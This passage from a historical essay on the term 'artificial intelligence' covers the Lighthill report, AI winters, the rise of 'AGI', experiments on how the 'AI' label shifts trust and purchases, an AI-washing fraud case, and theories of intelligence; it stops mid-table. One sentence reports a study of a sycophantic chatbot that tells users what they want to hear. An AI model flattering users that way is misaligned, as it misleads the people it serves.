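The name first ran into serious trouble in Britain, where the applied mathematician James Lighthill submitted a survey of AI research to the Science Research Council in 1972. The council published it the following year. Lighthill approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding the ambitious work that was supposed to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. In Haigh's terms, he was attacking the brand's power to unite different things, because he thought AI consisted of two useful subjects with very little between them.

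Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, finds that the council gave Lighthill preliminary direction, and traces his criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. Michie complained into the 1980s that Lighthill, who had charged the council for thirty-nine days' work, had been unqualified and too hasty.

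Lighthill's report hurt Michie much more than it hurt the name "artificial intelligence". Michie, its most prominent victim, preferred to call his subject "machine intelligence" rather than use the name in Lighthill's title. In 1974 Edinburgh set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton took his doctorate in AI at the university a few years later. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines, although he was not a neutral judge.

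Some people in Britain looked for other names. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who thought AI was worth funding mainly for what it showed about human thought, proposed "cognitive science" in his published comment on the report. When the British government began spending heavily on computing research again in 1983, its Alvey program put AI under the heading "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

Haigh argues that there was no "first AI winter" from 1974 to 1980, the wider collapse that many histories blame on Lighthill. Membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. By then one in eleven ACM members belonged to it, and it had grown far faster than the ACM as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books through the 1970s, while "cybernetics"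 and "automata" declined, according to Google's Ngram Viewer.

Haigh accepts that the best-known American laboratories had a harder time. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use, and the informal contracts that had supported MIT and Stanford became harder to get. People from those laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field.

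Joining an interest group takes little commitment, and membership figures don't show how much money anyone had. Even so, these figures fit poorly with a simple version of Haigh's own account of AI as a brand. More people than ever joined a group with AI in its name while the most generous funders became stricter and a government report attacked the field. The phrase had also stopped spreading for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA funding was generous. Haigh could reply that the 1970s were good times for everyone outside a few rich laboratories. But then the decade can't show what people do with the label in bad times, and the account has to be tested on the late 1980s instead.

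### Programs called UNDERSTAND

The most famous complaint about AI's vocabulary in the 1970s came from inside the field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, published in SIGART's bulletin, Drew McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He defended the willingness to explore weird ideas, but he wanted his colleagues to be stricter in judging what they had achieved.

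McDermott criticized the names that researchers gave to pieces of their own programs. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints the central passage of his criticism from Melanie Mitchell's paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to prove. McDermott advised him to call it G0034, a meaningless label like those a computer generates automatically, and then see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Shwartz (2020), in *Revisiting AI Meets Natural Stupidity*, gives the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's 1959 program, as an example of the names McDermott had in mind. The program disappointed its makers when they tried it on problems unlike the logic theorems they had started with.

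Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU shows why the advice was sensible. Winograd presented it in 1971 as a program for understanding natural language. It answered complicated questions about a tabletop of colored blocks so well that students were still reading the dialogue decades later. He eventually admitted that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even in its world of blocks.

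McDermott's complaint was mainly about researchers deceiving themselves, while the charge that AI is a marketing term is about selling to others. He thought a researcher with a program called UNDERSTAND might mislead many people, "most prominently himself". His advice is also hard to apply to the name of the field. UNDERSTAND describes a program that already exists, so the description can already be false, but McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" for what researchers were trying to build. McDermott's test applies to the field's name only when someone uses it for a finished product.

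### Renaming the projects

Shwartz, a former colleague of McDermott's at Yale, recalls that by the early 1980s sellers were rebranding nearly every software product as containing some form of AI. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that applied a few hundred rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One of them, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

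People often promoted the name "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "AI". At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase was as common in books as "artificial intelligence".

In *The Dark Ages of AI*, a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 meeting, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) discussed what might go wrong. McDermott described a deep unease among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its national computing project, the startups would collapse and funding for AI research would dry up. Researchers would then rush to rename their projects. He said some people were calling this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

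He called the scenario unlikely, but most of it came true within about five years. The Pentagon gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to the "grand challenges" of high-performance computing. Companies that had bought expert systems found they needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its height.

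When groups inside companies could no longer win resources by associating themselves with AI, some continued under other names. Developers sold the rule-based methods of expert systems as "business logic", while other researchers spoke of knowledge-based systems or machine learning. This renaming is the best evidence in the history for the brand account, because in the case of business logic the basic idea stayed the same and only the name changed after the funding disappeared.

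At universities, Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers, though grants became harder to get and there was less work for students and postdocs. Tenured professors can keep an unfashionable label more easily than startups looking for investors. The slump may not have been worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

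Use of "expert systems", the supposedly safer name, fell faster than use of "artificial intelligence" because the term referred to one method and one short-lived industry. The vagueness that critics dislike in "AI" may have kept the name in use, since people could still apply it to whatever came next.

### Neural networks return to the label

The next method was neural networks, an old approach that AI researchers had rejected. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the limits of the simplest networks, and by the 1980s the main AI textbooks covered only programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. Patrick Winston's textbook never mentioned neural networks, and Elaine Rich's dismissed them in two sentences.

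The researchers who kept working on neural networks did so in psychology and engineering departments, mostly outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. From 1987 they had their own conference, on neural information processing systems, which eventually grew much larger than the American AI association's meeting. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee and found that few were interested.

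Haigh gives two reasons why these researchers avoided the name. The AI winter had stigmatized it, as the brand account predicts. But supporters of the symbolic approach also dominated the AI associations, and neural-network researchers felt more comfortable elsewhere. The second reason reflects a scientific disagreement, as did McCarthy's wish to stay clear of cybernetics, and it would have applied even if AI had been well funded.

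In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, built by Hinton with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won a well-known image recognition competition. Investment followed, at first under the names "machine learning" and "deep learning". Books began to mention machine learning more often than AI or even computer science. Later, "AI" became the preferred label again. Wooldridge wrote in a book published in 2021 that many machine learning experts might be irritated to hear their work called AI, but Haigh thinks that claim was already out of date when the book appeared.

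The computer industry usually discards names that have disappointed people. It replaced "electronic data processing" with "management information systems" and then with "knowledge management". In this case, researchers with a successful new name went back to one with a history of failure. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh attributes the return to popular culture, because most people have met artificial intelligences in films and novels, whereas "large language model" sounds technical. He suggests that people warned that large language models will kill us all would ask how, but that they would not need to ask this about artificial intelligence because everyone has seen a *Terminator* film.

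This is plausible, though Haigh offers it as a conviction and doesn't support it with letters, surveys or company records. Researchers adopted the name in good times, as the brand account predicts. But Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already spending billions on neural networks before the old label took over, so they didn't need the label to persuade them.

Another, simpler explanation is that "artificial intelligence" had become a more accurate name than "machine learning" for some researchers' work. Neural networks had begun to do things that the 1955 proposal listed, such as using language, and some of the people building them openly wanted to make machines with general intelligence, an aim that "machine learning" leaves out because it describes only a method.

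### Courses, textbooks and a changing goal

One objection to the view that AI was a brand is that it was a real discipline all along. Nils Nilsson asked in the title of a 1981–82 essay, listed in the 1984 index of AI Magazine, whether AI was "Engineering, Science, or Slogan?" People could reasonably answer that it was all three.

Haigh accepts much of this. He studied AI at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, when the label was deeply unfashionable, and felt that his teachers were teaching him well-established techniques competently. On his page about the *AI History Project*, he writes that from the 1960s to the 1980s AI had the usual courses, journals, conferences, textbooks and lab assignments. He calls this "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine work within an established field, and says it "somehow coexisted" with talk of a revolution that was always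 ten years away.

AI moved from a specialist course to a core subject in the ACM's recommended curricula. In 1968 it was one of 22 courses, meant for master's students and a few undergraduates, and the description suggested that teachers might simply survey some accomplishments. By 1991 it was one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. The AI winter had begun by then, so universities were making AI compulsory just as companies were removing the term from their products. *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026) also finds continuity in the research, which it describes as a web of ideas that mutate, recombine and sometimes fade.

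The field's goals changed more than its institutions did. In his 1977 textbook, Winston gave the central goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. In 1983 Rich defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people were, for the moment, better at. She liked this definition because it avoided philosophical disputes, but it also means that a problem stops counting as AI once someone solves it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." McCarthy had chosen the name to declare an ambition that most people using it no longer shared by the 1990s.

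### A new name for the old ambition

Anyone who still wanted to build a machine with the full range of human abilities now needed another term. The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, who wanted to warn about such machines. He meant systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, could reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He added "general" because the military already had plenty of software called AI, which was not what worried him.

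Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, the researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at a startup, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Neither knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel used the name, choosing the kind of ambitious title that Shannon had avoided with *Automata Studies*. The book came out in 2007, and a series of AGI conferences began the next year.

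These men are unlikely to have chosen the term for money. In the early 2000s interest in AI was near its lowest point, and many researchers considered human-level machine intelligence a subject for cranks. A more ambitious label than "AI" was more likely to put funders off than to attract them. The evidence suggests that these men, like McCarthy, wanted to declare a goal, and it is stronger in their case because so little funding was available.

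By 2018, companies could use the term AGI to attract staff and investors, whatever Goertzel and Legg had intended when they chose it as a book title. Legg cofounded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and OpenAI put AGI at the center of its charter in 2018. Haigh describes AGI as a revival of the field's early dream and credits Legg with popularizing it.

### Superintelligence in company names

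Once the largest companies were all pursuing AGI, the term no longer set anyone apart. In June 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, cofounded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September without a product. In mid-2025 Meta gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and that November Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team.

Meta's case looks most like a rebranding, because the company already had large AI teams and was trying to recover from the poor reception of its latest models. Sutskever's case is harder to judge. Investors might have funded one of the makers of AlexNet under almost any company name, just as the Rockefeller Foundation may have been paying for Shannon's reputation in 1955. He also said his company would build superintelligence before selling anything else, so the name at least matched the plan.

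Meanwhile, executives were backing away from "AGI". Sam Altman of OpenAI told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term", because people defined it in so many ways. That summer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a podcast interview that both "AGI" and "superintelligence" sounded like marketing terms. In an essay the year before, he had used "powerful AI" instead.

Researchers in the 1990s dropped "AI" when it was costing them money, but Altman and Amodei criticized "AGI" during an enormous boom, which we wouldn't expect if the term were simply a brand. One possible reason is that a distant goal is easier to advertise than a near one. In 2007 nobody had reason to ask Goertzel whether he had reached AGI. By 2025 journalists were asking executives that question every few months, and a company that used the term had to say either that it had succeeded or what was still missing.

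## Whether the label "AI" changes what people believe and buy

The executives who tired of "AGI" in 2025 kept using "AI", presumably because they thought it still helped them. Researchers can measure the label's marketing effect today by giving different people the same description under different names and comparing what they believe or want to buy.

### One system, ten names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test, two online experiments whose plans the researchers registered before collecting data. In the first, 397 native English speakers, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no other information about the system. They rated whatever the term brought to mind on six properties,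 including how complex, familiar, human-like and capable it seemed.

Participants thought of AI as more human-like than most of the alternatives, and as more capable than an algorithm, an automated system or a statistical model. But they rated a "computer" or "computer program" about as capable as AI. The choice of term affected how familiar the technology seemed more than how capable it seemed, explaining 44% of the variation in familiarity and 18% of the variation in the capability ratings.

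The higher rating for AI also disappeared when the same participants compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, using a five-point scale. No term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points, compared with about 1.8 points between the best and worst tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made people treat every term as simply "not a human".

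In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. Either a factory was assigning maintenance jobs, or a call center was evaluating an employee by analyzing the content and tone of his calls. The decision-maker was a human manager or a system with one of six names. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence". For two of those names, the order was the reverse of the capability ratings:

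| Term | Capability compared with "AI" | Trust compared with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Lower | Higher |
| Sophisticated statistical model | Lower | Higher |
| Automated system | Lower | No clear difference |
| Computer program | About the same | No clear difference |

Trust depended more on the system's job than on its name. On a seven-point scale, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 across the names used for the call-center system and from 4.60 to 5.28 in the factory, so even the least trusted name in the factory scored higher than the most trusted one in the call center. "Statistical model" was the most trusted name in the call center but the least trusted in the factory. The name also made more difference in the call center. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who are uneasy about a machine doing a job look harder at whatever information they have, which here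 was only the name. They expect the name to matter less once people know, for example, that a system made accurate predictions in 95% of test cases.

These results predate ChatGPT, and many more people have used something called AI since then. In a later experiment, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products in either human-like or plain language. Overall, people did not trust the products more when the language was human-like, and the type of product mattered more. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A simple notice that the system was AI made no significant difference to what they thought of it. Explicit warnings about the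 sycophancy or its impact lowered their trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations.

These two studies give little support to the idea that the word "AI" alone makes people credulous. Neither replicates Langer's work, though, since one changed the language around the product and the other told people something they had probably guessed.

### Shoppers

Labeling a product "AI" may make people less likely to buy it. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports a series of experiments by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less likely to say it would buy the television. The label was a disadvantage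 in all eight product and service categories the researchers tested.

Fortune (2024) describes a comparison of the labels "AI-powered" and "high tech" with about 200 participants. This is a tougher test because "high tech" is also an advertising phrase. If participants merely disliked hype, they should have responded badly to both labels, but they preferred the "high tech" products.

Cicek argues that mentioning AI lowers "emotional trust", which makes people less willing to buy. The effect was stronger for purchases that people find risky, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. *Between Innovation and Caution* also treats perceived risk as a barrier to buying AI products. Similarly, Langer found that the name mattered more for judging an employee than for assigning him a machine to check. In both Cicek's and Langer's studies, people reacted more strongly to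 the word when they had more reason to worry about a mistake.

People in these experiments only said what they would buy. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a field experiment with real shoppers on a large car-selling site in Asia, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. From November 2024 to August 2025, the site randomly assigned 152,634 users to see review summaries labeled "AI-generated", summaries credited to a human editor, or summaries with no attribution. The researchers tracked dealer appointments and purchases, and concluded that disclosing the use of AI backfired.

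However, the label in that experiment described who wrote the summary and did not describe the car. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) has the same limit. According to its title, people find content less accurate when it has an AI label, but the label's other effects are limited. Someone could distrust a review written by AI and still pay extra for a car that uses AI to park itself, so these results add little to Cicek's.

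### Investors

Investors seem to like the label much more than shoppers do, but the evidence about investors is weaker because nobody has randomly assigned the label to companies.

The best-known figures come from MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm. Barclays' *New research from MMC Ventures identifies 'the age of the AI entrepreneur'* (2019) announced that one in twelve new European startups was an AI company, up from one in fifty in 2013. The full report, *The State of AI 2019* (Kelnar, 2019), declared that AI had "come of age" after seven false dawns since the 1950s. Newspapers were more interested in another finding. MMC had individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in thirteen countries, and only 1,580 fitted MMC's definition of AI, according to HEC Paris, a business school. The other 1,250 were 44% of the total, which newspapers rounded down to 40% in their headlines.

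The startups had not necessarily called themselves AI companies, according to a Forbes correction relayed by The Quint, although many readers took the figure to mean that two in five founders were lying. Outside analytics websites had often classified the companies, and MMC's head of research said that most of them would have known about the classification. A founder who knowingly leaves a flattering mistake uncorrected still benefits from the label, but hasn't made a false claim.

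The count also depends on how AI is defined. HEC Paris gives MMC's definition as computer systems that can perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", which is close to the one in the 1955 proposal and just as open to interpretation. The Quint says that the rejected startups did not use AI in a way that was "material" to their business. A shop with a chatbot on its website might meet MMC's definition, but the chatbot would probably not be material to its business.

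MMC also found that companies with the AI label could attract 15 to 50 percent more funding than other technology firms, but the label may not be the cause. Firms that really build AI may need more money because they hire scarcer specialists or attempt harder things. A fairer test would compare the 1,250 misclassified startups with similar firms that nobody called AI. If the misclassified startups also raised more, the label would be a much more likely cause. Nisli (2026) makes a stronger claim than MMC's comparison can support, writing on a law journal's blog that the AI label is "a pricing mechanism" and that a startup's valuation climbs as its exaggerations grow.

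The most striking recent case is Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers, which announced on 15 April 2026 that it would rent out computing power for AI and change its name to NewBird AI. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026) notes that the company had no experience in the field. Its shares rose about 600% that afternoon. According to Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day*, they reached $24.31 before closing at $16.99, so anyone who bought at the peak had lost 30% by the end of the day.

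The "AI" in the new name may not explain all of this, although Footwear Magazine more or less credits it. Allbirds changed its business plan at the same time and announced $50 million in new financing, more than the $39 million it was getting for its shoe business. Buyers could also make money without believing in NewBird AI, if someone else paid more an hour later.

Wahba compares the episode with Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain during the cryptocurrency boom. Its shares soared too, and the Nasdaq exchange delisted them within months. Since the word "blockchain" had a similar effect, the gain probably depends on whatever investors are excited about at the time, and little on the phrase "artificial intelligence" in particular.

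### The shopping app

A company is "AI washing" when it falsely claims to use AI or exaggerates how much it uses. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means making false or exaggerated environmental claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, has brought several AI-washing cases. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) against Albert Saniger, the founder of the startup Nate, gives the fullest account of one.

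Nate's app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Saniger told investors that AI would fill in the sizes, addresses and payment details. One presentation described the app as "a digital assistant able to transact online without human intervention", and another described the app's neural networks as able to "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". In February 2020 an investor's employee asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites its customers used most.

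According to the SEC, people, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were placing virtually all of the orders by hand at that point. Saniger allegedly had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

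Nate did try to build what it was selling. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which announced a parallel criminal case, says that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that the technology never completed purchases consistently. In the fall of 2021 he had engineers build simple bots of a kind he had previously dismissed as "dumb bots". In June 2022 a news article questioned the company's use of AI. Nate's next funding round failed, and it closed in January 2023. Investors had put in more than $42 million and lost nearly all of it. Saniger had sold about $3 million of his own shares.

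These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The briefing reports that his is the first case about AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement or guilty plea. In earlier cases, two investment advisers paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting anything, and the former head of the advertising company Kubient pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reports that in October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors.

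The SEC's complaint distinguishes between AI and bots, calling bots a much less advanced form of automation. Saniger's lawyers could argue about where that line falls. But if people were doing the work, the government can show that his figure of 93% to 97% was false without defining intelligence. Most cases of AI washing are probably like this, because prosecutors would rather prove that a number is false than argue about what counts as AI. A company that calls an ordinary statistical model "AI" would be much harder to prosecute.

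The case is also weaker evidence for the power of the label than it first appears. Prosecutors say that Saniger exploited the "promise and allure" of AI, and he may well have. But investors were also putting money into a promise that software would handle each order in seconds without paid labor, which would have been valuable even if it had been called "automated checkout".

### Why this doesn't settle 1955

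Investors and shoppers react differently to the label "AI", perhaps because they have different things at stake. An investor in an AI company shares in the profits if the technology works and can sell to someone more optimistic if it doesn't, whereas a shopper has to use the product. This explanation is a guess, and the evidence about shoppers, which comes from controlled experiments, is stronger than the evidence about investors, which comes from a funding comparison and some dramatic anecdotes.

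Either way, these reactions are a poor guide to how the Rockefeller Foundation would have reacted to "artificial intelligence" in 1955. People today have decades of associations with the phrase, from films, chatbots and share prices. Robert Morison, who handled the application, had almost none and had to learn from the proposal what the applicants meant. The effect has also changed direction before. In the early 1990s, companies were taking "AI" off their products, and the Allbirds experiment might well have made the shares fall.

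A marketing effect in 2026, such as the name helping a failing shoe company raise its share price, would be evidence about McCarthy's motive only if he could have foreseen that kind of effect when he was planning a summer workshop.

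## Attempts to define and measure intelligence

In 1955 McCarthy and his colleagues defined their problem as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. That left the task of defining human intelligence to psychologists, who had been testing it for fifty years without agreeing on what it was.

### What the psychologists said

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. Binet meant it for children with learning problems, and it predicted how well children did at school. Lewis Terman of Stanford University adapted it for Americans, and the US Army used tests descended from it to sort recruits. Psychologists already had plenty of intelligence scores by 1921, when the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium in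 which leading researchers explained what they thought intelligence was.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later quoted definitions from ten of the contributors in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Terman defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking", Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations, Walter Dearborn as the ability to learn from experience, and Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". V. A. C. Henmon also included the knowledge a person already had. M. E. Haggerty listed eight mental functions, from sensation to reasoning. Four of the ten definitions are mainly about learning or adapting, and the other six differ in what they emphasize.

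The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen experts. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, reports that they all gave somewhat different answers. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, think many definitions of intelligence mean the same thing in different words. They quote a statement, signed by 52 experts, that describes intelligence as a very general capability. The statement also lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. A list this broad is easier to agree on because nearly every expert can find the ability they favor on it. The experts mostly agreed about which abilities belong on the list but disagreed about which matters most, as Gallie expected of a contested concept.

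In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests". This is an operational definition, published four years before Bridgman's best-known statement of the idea, and it has the same weakness, because it implies that an intelligence test can't mismeasure intelligence. David Wechsler, who designed the tests that later became standard, thought the early ones relied too much on words and so underrated some intelligent people, such as the deaf. On Boring's definition this complaint makes no sense, because a deaf person's intelligence would simply be their test score.

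### What a correlation shows

Boring's remark is still more useful as a definition than it seems, because different intelligence tests give similar results. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general factor, which he called *g*. Psychologists estimate a person's *g* from scores on many different tasks, and some define intelligence as *g*.

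The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that one ability lies behind all the scores. Suppose memory, language and spatial sense are unrelated abilities, and each of three tests depends equally on a different pair of them. Any two tests share one ability, so their scores will have a correlation of 0.5. A psychologist who looked only at the scores would find a general factor, although no ability contributes to all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this kind of objection to Spearman's theory in 1916. Spearman could still have been right about people, but he needed evidence besides the correlations, such as evidence about the brain.

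Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, compares *g*, the general factor of intelligence, to physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the scores would correlate, and we could calculate a general factor of fitness. We wouldn't conclude that a very fit person could do any physical task, since human bodies can't function on the surface of Venus. Similarly, *g* covers the tasks that psychologists include in human tests, and they leave out tasks that no human can do. Chollet thinks the human mind is specialized in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

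The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the most famous objection to *g*, on both moral and statistical grounds, in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that psychologists had mistaken a statistical summary for a thing inside the head and used it to rank people and races on a single scale. Bender relies on Gould when she calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". If she is right, nobody can define artificial intelligence by comparing it with human intelligence, because human intelligence itself has no clear definition.

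Psychometricians, psychologists who specialize in mental measurement, can reply that a measure may predict well before anyone agrees on a definition of what it measures. Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Universal Intelligence* that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable and reliable tests in psychology, and that their scores predict academic performance well. Similarly, doctors and brewers used thermometers for generations while physicists still disagreed about what heat was.

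This is a good reply to the charge that the tests measure nothing. The racist uses that Gould described are a reason to distrust some of the people who interpreted the scores, but they don't show whether the scores predict anything. But the reply doesn't show that the tests measure intelligence rather than some useful part of it. It also doesn't apply to machines, which is where Bender wants to use the objection.

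A person's test score helps predict how well they will do at other tasks because people use general abilities to earn it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used more general abilities to learn it, and we can expect those abilities to show up elsewhere. A program can score well without them. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet says that in such cases the developers, not the program, solve the problems in the abstract and then write the solution into the code. Legg and Hutter warn that a machine could get a respectable IQ score from a collection of such tricks and be nearly useless at anything else.

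### Turing changes the question

The mathematician Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence or using psychologists' tests to measure it. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he asked whether machines can think but declined to answer, because the answer would depend on what "machine" and "think" mean. He thought it absurd to settle those meanings by surveying how people ordinarily use the words.

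Turing proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him. Then a machine takes the man's place. In place of his original question, Turing asked whether the interrogator would now guess wrong as often as before. The typed messages hide the machine's body and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, and an open conversation can cover almost any subject.

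Turing offered the imitation game as a substitute for a definition of intelligence, though people often treat it as a definition. Chollet calls it an argumentative device and thinks it has misled the field, because it leaves the definition to judges who don't have a clear one. The judges are also unreliable. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed a version of the test because a judge decided that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

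The philosopher Ned Block objected that a machine could in theory pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Others have objected that an intelligent machine might fail because it wasn't human enough. For example, a machine that could multiply large numbers instantly would have to pretend to be slow. Bender cites ELIZA, a chatbot published by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, as a practical example of how little a program may need in order to seem human. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions.

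Turing's game therefore measures resemblance to people, and the 1955 proposal also defined intelligence by comparison with people. In the 2000s, half a century after naming the field, McCarthy kept a set of questions and answers on his website called *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* In it he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which doesn't mention humans. But to the question of whether there was a solid definition that didn't depend on relating intelligence to the human kind, he answered "Not yet". He explained that researchers still couldn't say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

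### Seventy definitions and a formula

Legg and Hutter thought they could define intelligence without relying on the human case at all. They collected about 70 definitions, half from psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, expert groups and AI researchers. Most described an individual dealing with an environment, some kind of success or goal, and an ability to adapt when the environment or goal changes. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

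The two researchers then expressed this definition mathematically. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. A chess environment, for example, might give a reward for winning. They considered every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.

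There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones. They measured the complexity of an environment, K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An agent's universal intelligence is then

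intelligence of agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then continues with 58, but no tester would accept that answer.

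Suppose the formula covers only two environments. In environment 1, the agent earns rewards by pressing the same button repeatedly. In environment 2, it has to alternate between two buttons. If K is 2 for environment 1 and 5 for environment 2, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, and agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. Agent B earns more in total, but agent A is more intelligent by this measure because it does better in the simpler environment.

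But the length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. Legg and Hutter's formula requires a choice of "reference machine", an idealized computer that plays the part of the language. On another reference machine, alternating might be a built-in command while repetition takes several steps to describe. The two complexities could then change places, and so would the agents:

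| Reference machine | K of environments 1 and 2 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition is easy to describe | 2 and 5 | 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.228 | 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.156 |
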